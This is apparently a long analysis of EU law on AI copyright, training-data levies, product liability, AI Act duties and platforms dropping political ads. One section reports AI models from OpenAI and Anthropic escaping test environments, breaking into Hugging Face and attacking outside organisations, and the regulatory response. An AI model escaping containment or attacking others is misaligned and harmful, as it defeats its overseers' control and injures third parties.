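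Other scholars worry that the Court could give rightholders too much control. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of academics before Szpunar gave his opinion, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which mostly foreign multinationals offer AI as a service. The society doubts that this would secure creators' consent or distribute the revenue fairly. The worry is reasonable, since Google can afford hundreds of contracts and a start-up cannot. Szpunar's opinion avoids much of the danger by leaving facts free to use and generally allowing training. Even without needing licences, a small developer could still struggle to build reliable safeguards against close copying.

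In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) had criticised Szpunar's questions at the hearing that March and asked whether the case would end the distinction between a model's inputs and outputs. In the opinion, Szpunar largely keeps training and answers apart, but he links the two for retrieval, because unlawful access to an article can make the copying illegal even when the answer is harmless.

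### What Google could do

Kitson (2026) reported in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that a ruling against Google could force it to pay for news content. But if the judges adopt Szpunar's test, Google will have cheaper ways to comply.

Google could filter Gemini's answers by comparing each one with the retrieved articles before showing it, and rewriting any passage that was too close. A program can easily find identical wording, but judging whether a paraphrase still follows an article's way of telling the story is much harder, so a strict filter would also rewrite some harmless passages. Rewriting may also introduce errors, especially in quotations, where the exact words matter. But Google could apply one filter to every publisher without negotiating with any of them. Szpunar thinks Google already seems to have appropriate measures. If so, it might have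 to change little.

Licences would be worth buying where a filter cannot replace them. Google would need permission to fetch paywalled articles, or to offer users long extracts and close retellings. It already has snippet contracts with many European publishers and could try to extend them to Gemini. Publishers of ordinary free news would have less to sell, because Google could use their facts without paying.

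Google could also stop retrieving articles from publishers that demand too much. Szpunar gave a second opinion on 19 November 2026 about a Belgian law that sets up supervised negotiations between publishers and online services. He thinks a country may require these talks and make platforms disclose the data needed to set a price, but both sides must remain free not to sign a contract. Publishers must also be able to refuse the use of their work or allow it for free, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). On that reasoning, no member state could make chatbot developers pay publishers a fee that the publishers cannot waive, like the one Spain introduced in 2014.

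Google would benefit from being free to drop newspapers instead of paying them, because it could make each one choose between granting a free licence and disappearing from Gemini's answers. In Germany, most publishers gave in when Google made a similar offer over snippets. The tactic would be riskier now, because France's competition authority ordered Google in 2020 not to let payment talks affect how it showed publishers' content, and the Commission is already investigating Google.

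Switching off news answers across the EU would be the closest equivalent to closing Google News in Spain, but it would make little sense under Szpunar's test. Google would lose everything news adds to Gemini in the EU to avoid a duty it could largely meet with a filter. Users who wanted to know about an election or a storm could open a rival chatbot. Google would still face claims over past answers, such as Like Company's.

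A stricter judgment could require the publisher's permission for every copy made during retrieval. Filtering Gemini's answers would then not help, because the infringement would occur before Gemini wrote them. Google would have to license articles or stop retrieving them. It might still keep news in Gemini if enough publishers licensed their articles for free. A general shutdown would become likely only if too few did and the rest asked for more than news answers were worth to Google.

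## Proposals to make AI developers pay for training data

Szpunar's opinion on Gemini interprets current law, which, in his provisional view, lets developers train on most openly available works without paying. Several governments, the European Parliament and some campaigners want to change that law. By early December 2026 they had produced a resolution, a consultation, a joint call and some detailed designs, but the European Commission, which has to make the formal proposal, had not yet published a draft.

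### What developers must do now

The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive covers automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Unless the rightholder has opted out, a developer may rely on it even to build a commercial product, and may keep the copies it makes for as long as the analysis requires. Rightholders cannot opt out of the separate exception in Article 3 for scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies.

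An opt-out gives a rightholder the power to refuse, and therefore to bargain, but no right to be paid. A developer that finds the price too high can leave the work out. The opt-out is also hard to use. A photographer can reserve her rights on her own website, but copies of her pictures on other people's blogs may carry no reservation. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free licences, complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and no respect for existing tools such as robots.txt. It wants the EU to develop a standard and keep a registry.

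Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has added two duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU:

- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4.
- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following an official template.

Under the template, larger developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, so most small websites will not appear in a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rightholders receive none of that money, and neither duty requires a developer to pay for training data.

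### Do the duties follow a model trained abroad?

Recital 106, a paragraph of the AI Act's preamble, states that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of this sentence. A recital explains a law but isn't binding, and the Court of Justice has long held that a preamble can't override a law's articles. The binding text, Article 53, requires developers to have a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright". EU copyright law doesn't govern copying in California, so one can argue that the policy need not cover copying there.

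The opposite reading is that the AI Act regulates products. The EU can make the sale of a product conditional on how it was made, wherever that happened, and Article 53 mentions opt-outs specifically. On this reading, the recital only confirms what the article already means. This seems the better interpretation, because otherwise the opt-out clause would hardly affect models trained in the United States, which include most of the leading ones. But no court has settled the matter, and even under this reading, enforcement is left to the Commission. If a Californian developer ignored a novelist's opt-out, the novelist could complain to the Commission but would probably have to sue over the copying under American law.

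The German music collecting society GEMA sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The Munich court applied US law to training that took place in the US, as Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, pointed out (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). She concluded that a payment rule tied only to training would cover too little.

### From Parliament's resolution to the German paper

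The European Parliament acted first, voting on 10 March 2026 for a report that called for a European register of every copyrighted work used to train AI models, including whether the artist had opted out (Euronews, *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training*, 2026). In the same resolution, it asked for a coherent licensing framework with a formal role for collecting societies, according to Mills (*EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, 2026). The resolution puts political pressure on the Commission but does not bind it.

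Axel Voss, the German member who led work on the report, had suggested an interim flat fee of 5–7% of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* objected that he had not specified whose revenue the fee would apply to or which activities it would cover. The omission matters because a company such as Google earns most of its money from advertising.

The Commission consulted interested parties from 29 September to 3 November. Its questions also covered pirated broadcasts of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. On AI, it said it wanted to improve creators' pay and make protected content easier for developers to obtain. Those aims conflict under the present system, because a stronger opt-out helps creators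 bargain but makes developers' work harder.

Later in November, Germany organised a joint call for the Commission to propose a law, with France, Poland and Spain among the supporters. The reported number of supporters varies by date and source. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) counted Germany and ten other countries on 17 November, and Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) counted Germany and 14 others on 20 November. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported 13 countries on 3 December.

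If the higher figure is right, the group has just enough members to pass a law in the Council, where national ministers vote. A law needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France, Poland and Spain together contain a little over half of the EU's population. The governments in the group have agreed that creators should be paid and that the Commission should act soon, but they have not agreed on who should pay or how much.

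Germany went further in its answer to the consultation, which the news agency dpa reported on 27 November. The government had not published the document by the following day, so the details come from press accounts. The government wants providers of generative AI to pay when their systems produce content that competes with human work, such as text, music or video. They would have to pay even if no particular work was recognisable in the output. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightholders who let developers train on their works for free. Those who opted out could still negotiate their own licences.

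Hubig had outlined the idea in a speech on 9 November. She argued that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the developer trained the model. Germany also wants any company offering models in the EU to prove that it complies with EU copyright law, regardless of where it trained them.

Cornelißen notes that the collecting societies had promoted payment for output before the government did. Robert Staats, a director of the writers' society VG Wort, sketched a right to such payment in November 2025, in a personal capacity, and GEMA asked for one in February 2026. The societies would administer the new money and deduct their costs from it, so they have an interest in the plan. That is a reason to want an independent estimate of those costs, though not an argument against the plan.

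According to its work programme, the Commission plans to propose a package of laws that touches on copyright in the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text, so a developer is unlikely to owe anything under a new EU law before 2028.

### Should training cost anything?

One of the two arguments creators make is about consent. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German creators' organisations, argued in its *Stellungnahme* that the constitutional protection of property includes the right to decide who may use or alter a work. It wants developers to need permission before they train, which would reverse the present rule. A payment for output would come on top of that permission.

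The other argument is that AI systems compete with the people whose work they learned from. An illustrator may lose commissions to a system trained on her pictures, even if it never reproduces one of them. Copyright law offers no good remedy, because it protects particular works and not an artist's share of the market. She would also have to prove that the developer used her pictures, which usually means finding a recognisable copy in the output. An automatic payment would not require this proof.

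The industry disputes the need for any change. In its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026), eco, the trade association of Germany's internet companies, called EU copyright law an already balanced basis for enforcing and exploiting rights. Its members would bear much of the cost of a new payment, but there are respectable arguments for its position. People have always been free to learn from books and pictures and then compete with those who made them, and a model makes very little use of any single work. Rightholders who object can opt out, and several large ones have secured licensing deals.

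The argument that AI models learn as human readers do would persuade more people if developers' opt-out tools worked better. It is also weaker than it seems, because a human reader normally pays for the book, or a library has paid for it, and one reader does not become a supplier to millions of customers. But the industry has a good point about cost, which the German government concedes. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that the government warns in its paper that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or limit their availability.

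### Open Future's levy

The most detailed design comes from Open Future, a European think tank that works on digital policy. In Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published on 10 November, it proposes a levy that would work as follows:

1. A company sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content. This is a market-access trigger, so the place of training makes no difference.
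2. The company pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into one EU-level fund.
3. In exchange, rightholders can no longer use Article 4 opt-outs to keep publicly available works out of training.
4. The fund gives the larger part of the money to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share goes to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

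The scheme excludes works behind a paywall, which their owners can still license. The levy doesn't cover retrieval. Research and the release of open-source models are exempt, but a company that sells access to such a model would owe the levy.

As with Spain's 2014 fee, rightholders could not waive the payment and would have to collect it through a collecting society. These rules would probably cause less trouble with AI training, because newspapers get no visits from being in a model's training data and so have much less reason to give their material away. The levy also depends on the developer's revenue and not on whose works it used, so no publisher could undercut the others by offering a free licence, as German publishers did in 2014.

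Creators would also lose the right to refuse training on work they publish openly. An illustrator who shows her portfolio online to find clients could keep developers from training on it only by putting it behind a login, where fewer clients would see it. For someone who objects to AI training on principle, a small annual payment would not make up for losing that right. Open Future and Initiative Urheberrecht disagree most on this point. A collective payment is also likely to be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that all developers together earn €20 billion a year from model access in the EU and pay a levy of 3%, and that 70% of the money goes to two million creators and rightholders. Each would receive an average of €210 a year, before the societies' costs.

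Creative Commons favours a levy that developers would pay into a general fund for open information. No rightholder would have a claim to a share, so nobody would need to estimate whose works mattered to a model. However, the levy would do little for individual rightholders such as illustrators.

Some developers like the idea of a levy. Mistral, the leading French developer, called for one earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, on its proposal but takes sole responsibility for it, so neither company necessarily agrees with every detail.

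A 3% levy on EU revenue would take 2.1% of total revenue from a European developer that earned 70% of its revenue in the EU, but only 0.36% from an American developer that earned 12% there. Mistral's support is therefore more than an attempt to tax American rivals. The company presumably expects something in return, most likely the end of opt-outs. Copyright law itself requires a developer that trains in France to respect opt-outs, while one that trains in California faces at most the disputed duty in the AI Act.

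### Individual licences and Spain's draft decree

The main alternative to a levy is to let rightholders and developers make their own contracts. Schwarzkopp notes that Warner Music and Universal Music have reached agreements with the song generators Suno and Udio, respectively. Large rightholders can do well this way, and they keep control over what they license.

Individual contracts don't work for small rightholders. If a developer wanted licences from a million of them and each contract took €200 of staff time, it would spend €200 million before paying anyone for their work. Open Future argues that licensing therefore takes place between the largest developers and the largest rightholders. Licences under Article 4 pay the rightholder, who is often a publisher or record label, so the money may not reach the people who made the works (University of Amsterdam paper, reported in Rijo, 2026,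 *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, weighs the trend towards individual deals against the possible advantages of collective payment.

GPT-NL is a language model from the Netherlands whose developers use only licensed training data. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* compared it with Apertus-8B, a smaller Swiss model trained on a larger and differently composed collection of text. Apertus did better on all four benchmarks, which covered factual knowledge, summarisation, reading comprehension and grammar. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing. The models differ in other ways, and Open Future, which wants a levy, acknowledges that the comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it is some evidence that a developer's model would perform much worse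 without publicly available text.

Wolters Kluwer's follow-up article, *GPT-NL respects copyright*, adds that the project has in effect recreated a levy through contracts. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make the system worth running, have no reason to sign.

In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI models. Normally a collecting society can license only its own members' works. With an extended licence, a society that represents enough rightholders of a given kind can also license the works of non-members, unless they object. A developer could have obtained the rights to most Spanish novels, for example, in one contract. Many authors and illustrators protested that the societies would be licensing their work without asking them first,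 and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

Unlike the 2014 fee, the draft let a developer decline the licence. A weakness that critics mentioned less often was that a developer that trained its model in France or the United States would not have needed an extended licence, because the 2019 directive allows such licences only for uses in the country concerned. Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, lists the same drawback in his review of the options, noting that an extended licence does not guarantee that the law of the place where the model is sold will apply.

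### What a developer could avoid

These designs leave a reluctant developer with different ways out.

| Design | Train outside the EU | Drop European content | Leave the EU market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs and individual licences | Avoids EU copyright claims over training, but probably not Article 53 | Avoids payment | Ends the Article 53 duties |
| Spain's 2024 draft | Avoids the licence | Avoids the licence | Gains nothing more |
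| German payment for output | Gains nothing | Probably gains nothing | Ends future payments |
| Open Future's levy | Gains nothing | Gains nothing, unless it drops all publicly available content | Ends future payments |

With individual licences, a developer has no reason to leave Europe over price, because it can train its models without any work that costs too much. The models might perform somewhat worse in smaller languages, where there is less text to replace what the developer drops. Spain's draft would have been even easier to avoid. Developers are therefore unlikely to leave over either design, but neither can raise much money from a developer that doesn't want to pay.

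The German plan and Open Future's levy are harder to escape because a company would not owe less if it dropped particular content. The same is true of Australia's charge, which applies to platforms with or without news. If Szpunar's opinion in the Belgian case is right, only the EU could require an unwaivable payment to publishers, which it could do by amending its directive.

A developer could still change its product. Under the German plan, much depends on which output "competes" with human work. Cornelißen finds it plausible that advertising copy and pictures would count, but thinks it is completely unclear whether computer code would. If the rule charged for generated music, Google could switch off its music model, Lyria, in the EU and keep selling Gemini there. Suno sells little besides generated music, so it would have to pay or leave. If the charge varies with the type of output, developers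 are most likely to respond by withdrawing only some of their products or features.

Open Future's levy would apply to all model access, so removing one feature would save a developer only a percentage of what that feature earned. A developer could avoid more of the levy by attributing little of its revenue to model access. Google, for example, could include its chatbot free with a paid storage plan, or use the model in an ad-funded search engine, and then argue that it sells hardly any model access. Open Future lists how to measure "deemed" model access among its open questions, along with where to draw the boundary for open models and how large each share in the fund should be. The answers may affect large platforms' payments more than the levy's percentage does.

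### What the levy would cost

Under a levy on revenue, C in the exit condition (C + P > B + L) is the levy rate times the company's EU revenue. B can be large even for a company that reports a loss.

A hypothetical developer earns €17 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion from model access in the EU. Serving its EU customers costs €1 billion a year, mostly for computing. The company also assigns €1.3 billion of its research and training costs to Europe, so its accounts show a €300 million loss there. Leaving the EU would not save that €1.3 billion, because the company would still have to train the model for its other customers. It would lose €2 billion in revenue and save €1 billion in running costs, so B is €1 billion.

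A levy of 3% would cost this developer €60 million a year. If no other country copied the levy, the developer would be better off leaving the market only if the rate exceeded 50%.

The precedent could cost much more than the levy. Suppose every other country would adopt the same 3% levy if the developer paid in Europe, and none would if it left. P would then be 3% of the remaining €15 billion, or €450 million. Staying would still be much better, even under this assumption, which is the most extreme possible. There is also evidence against the assumption, because India's industry department proposed a mandatory, revenue-linked payment for AI training in a December 2025 working paper without waiting for the EU, according to Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*.

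The result changes if the fee applies to global revenue, as Voss suggested. At 6%, the middle of his range, the developer would owe €1.02 billion, more than the €1 billion it would earn in Europe.

| € million a year | 3% of EU revenue | 3% of EU revenue, copied everywhere | 6% of global revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, earnings in the EU | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C, cost of the payment | 60 | 60 | 1,020 |
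| P, precedent cost | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| L, liability after leaving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of staying and paying | 940 | 490 | −20 |

The size of a fee on a large platform depends heavily on which revenue it applies to. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, of which about $102 billion came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A 5% fee on its global revenue would have been $17.5 billion, or about 17% of its revenue from that region. Most of Alphabet's revenue came from advertising, which has little connection to model access. Voss may well have intended something narrower, but a law that applied the fee to global revenue would give even Google a reason to consider leaving.

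A levy on EU revenue is a greater risk for developers with thin margins. If a company keeps only 2% of its revenue after running costs, a 3% levy turns its profit into a loss. It would probably raise its prices first. To earn the same amount per customer, it would have to charge about 3.1% more, or €20.62 for a subscription that now costs €20. Its competitors would owe the same levy, so few customers would gain by switching.

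That assumes the competitors pay. A justice ministry spokesman left open how Germany would enforce its plan against Chinese providers, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*. A developer with no staff or assets in Europe could keep its service online without paying. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. Open Future's design would partly solve this problem. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a European cloud company that sold access to one would owe the levy itself. But a customer that ran the same model on its own computers would not owe the levy.

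## Liability for outputs and safety duties

A developer can calculate a 3% levy from its accounts. It can't do the same for a law that makes it pay for the harm its products cause, or that requires it to keep its models safe. The cost then depends on what goes wrong, what courts award and how much the developer spends on prevention. As a rough formula, the yearly cost of staying under such a law is

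C = s + n × d

where s is the spending on safety, n is the number of successful claims and d is the average award. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot faces 200 successful claims a year of €500,000 each, or €100 million. If better testing and filters cost €20 million a year and prevent three-quarters of the harm, 50 claims remain and the total falls to €45 million. Better engineering would not have reduced what Google owed Spanish publishers for each snippet.

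Leaving also saves a developer less under liability rules than under a fee, because people harmed by the product before the developer left can still sue. Part of C therefore becomes L, the liability after leaving. P, the precedent cost, is probably smaller than under a fee, because a developer can reuse much of one safety evaluation everywhere but would have to pay the full fee again in every country that copied it.

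### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new rules on defective products, which replace a 1985 directive, cover goods placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products they cover.

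The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

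With an AI system, most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. The directive therefore makes proof easier in stages:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
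3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot exclude liability through its terms of service, and it can generally face claims for ten years after the product reaches the market.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover money that an AI agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes the customer bear such losses. ActuIA adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it did nothing wrong. A European shop or bank that puts its name on an American model could therefore face the claim first.

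It is less clear whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court reasoned that the error was in the advice and not in the paper. A developer could argue that a wrong dosage from its chatbot is the same kind of error. The injured user could reply that the chatbot is software, which is now a product, and that its function is to produce answers. The user seems to have the better argument, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

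Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. The claimant has to use the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Such delays are fairly common, and Spain was late with the copyright directive.

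### The liability rules that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Where national law allowed such claims, the directive would have helped people sue over financial loss or discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

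*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Developers still face negligence claims under each country's own rules, but claimants have to find the evidence without the directive's help. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when one company builds a model and another builds the product. Countries can fill such gaps separately. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) notes that Italy issued a decree in September 2026 to implement the AI Act's provisions on liability.

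### GEMA v OpenAI

A developer can also be liable for copyrighted text that its model has memorised. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine German song lyrics, in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) lists Herbert Grönemeyer and Inga Humpe among the artists.

The court found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, contained the lyrics in a form from which they could be reproduced. It held that this memorisation was itself a copy, as the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains. OpenAI had argued that its models store patterns learned from all their training data, not any particular text. The court's view is persuasive for lyrics that a model reproduces nearly word for word after a simple request, since it makes little practical difference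 whether a computer stores a text as letters or as numbers that produce the letters. It applies much less clearly to works that a model learned from but cannot repeat. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that an image model made by Stability AI did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its answers. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). OpenAI also had to disclose the revenue it earned from the copies and compensate GEMA for past and future damage.

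OpenAI would still owe compensation for past infringement if it left Germany. But the order on storage applies only to infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI could comply with that part by running its models on servers elsewhere. It would still have to keep the lyrics out of answers to German users. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised that removing training data from a finished model is hard, and suggests filters, licences or retraining. A filter for nine songs is cheap, and Klos expected the commercial effect on OpenAI to be manageable. GEMA's wider aim of collecting licence fees for both training and outputs would cost OpenAI more.

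The judgment is not final, as OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the lower court chose not to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice and pointed to the Like Company case, which was already pending there.

### What the AI Act requires for safety

Besides its copyright duties, the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on the model the information they need. Free open-source models are largely exempt from this. The act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must:

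- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and require changes. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, so in some cases the regulator, rather than the developer, would end the sale.

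The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company, is the same as for a breach of the copyright duties. For the hypothetical developer in the previous section, that is €510 million. If the developer put its chance of receiving the maximum fine at 10% each year, the expected annual cost would be €51 million, far too little to make it give up the €1 billion it earns in Europe. Leaving would also not remove a fine for rules it had already broken.

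### Signing or refusing the code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter turns the act's general duties into ten commitments, many of them about how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of these, which requires a developer to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The developer must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This takes management time, but unlike a levy, its cost does not grow with the developer's European sales.

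More than two dozen companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

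Neither Meta nor xAI left the EU. The act binds developers whether or not they sign the code, and a company that refuses the code has to show compliance another way. The two companies therefore gave up a convenient way to prove compliance but kept their European customers. Such a refusal is a poor predictor of withdrawal, though it shows which duties a company is most likely to contest.

### The first cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

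In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test environment meant to keep them off the internet. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

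The Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organisations based in the EU. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

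*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and both incidents happened during tests. But it also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

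The text supports both readings. The Commission's case would be stronger for a model already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale. If the exemption applies, a developer can avoid the duties by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. If the Commission's reading prevails, a Californian company that sells a model in the EU could be answerable to the Commission for experiments it runs in California. That would add more to the cost of staying in the EU market than the code's paperwork does, though most developers would presumably still find it cheaper to improve their test environments than to leave.

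### Google and Meta stop selling political advertising

In July 2025, the month it refused the code, Meta announced that it would leave the EU market for political advertising before a new regulation took effect on 10 October. Google had announced the same decision in November 2024. The regulation requires platforms to label political ads and disclose the sponsor, the election or issue, the amount paid and the targeting method, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*. Platforms need a person's explicit and separate consent to use personal data for targeting these ads, and may not use some data at all, such as ethnic origin or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote, according to Android Central's *Google to stop showing political ads, paid YouTube promotions in the EU*.

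There was a good case for a law on political advertising. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* argues that a decade of voluntary schemes had failed to show consistently who was paying to influence voters. The platforms objected mainly that they could not tell which ads the law covered. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024), Google complained of a very broad definition of political advertising, a lack of reliable data on local elections in 27 countries, and technical guidance that might arrive only months before the deadline. Meta said in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) that even a redesigned product might not satisfy regulators.

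Disclosure alone would probably not have driven them out, since both companies had verified political advertisers and published their ads for years. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online campaigning, attributes their exit to the limits on targeting. Meta could not guarantee that its system didn't use sensitive data to choose an ad's audience. To comply, it would have had to run political ads differently from all others, which made the unclear definition of a political ad much more important.

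### How little the ads were worth

EDMO BELUX, a Belgian and Luxembourgish research centre on disinformation, counted 30,000 political ads on Meta and Google, costing €8.7 million, in 15 EU countries between April and June 2024, around the European elections. Pulse Z estimates that the withdrawal removed about €87 million a year in spending. That is exactly ten times the EDMO BELUX figure, so one of the two may have a misplaced decimal point. But €8.7 million is certainly too low for the whole EU over a full year, because political advertisers in Germany alone spent around €14 million in the three months before the 2025 federal election.

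Even on the higher estimate, Meta and Google together earned €87 million from political ads in the EU, less than 0.02% of the combined worldwide revenue of Meta and Google's parent company in 2024. The maximum fine under the regulation is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion for Meta. A 1% chance of that fine would have an expected cost to Meta of about as much as both companies earned from the ads. Who Targets Me thought any large fine very unlikely while the US government was treating EU technology rules as a trade issue. On that view, the companies gave up political ads, which were worth little to them, mainly because complying was a nuisance.

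Meta may also have wanted to avoid setting a precedent. It called the regulation "yet another threat to the principles of personalized advertising", which earns Meta nearly all its revenue. If Meta had adapted its system to run political ads without sensitive data, regulators could have asked why it did not do the same for other ads. Google had faced a similar risk over snippets in Spain.

The companies also had little reason to fear losing customers to each other. TikTok and Microsoft did not sell political ads in the EU either, so an advertiser unhappy with Meta had few large platforms to move to.

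### What happened to the campaigns

Political parties adapted fairly quickly. For *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) spoke to campaigners in three German states that were about to vote in September 2026. They had moved money into posters, events, cinema advertising and regional newspapers. One political consultant told him that Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more posters than at the previous election. Some of the money that Google and Meta turned down therefore went to regional publishers. Spain's 2014 fee was also meant to help such publishers, but it was much less successful.

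Candidates missed being able to reach voters in a single district. Charities probably lost more, because Meta's ban also covers ads on social issues, and many charities had used Meta ads to find donors. Liberties (2024), a civil liberties network, and other groups had warned that Google's decision would restrict citizens' access to political debate.

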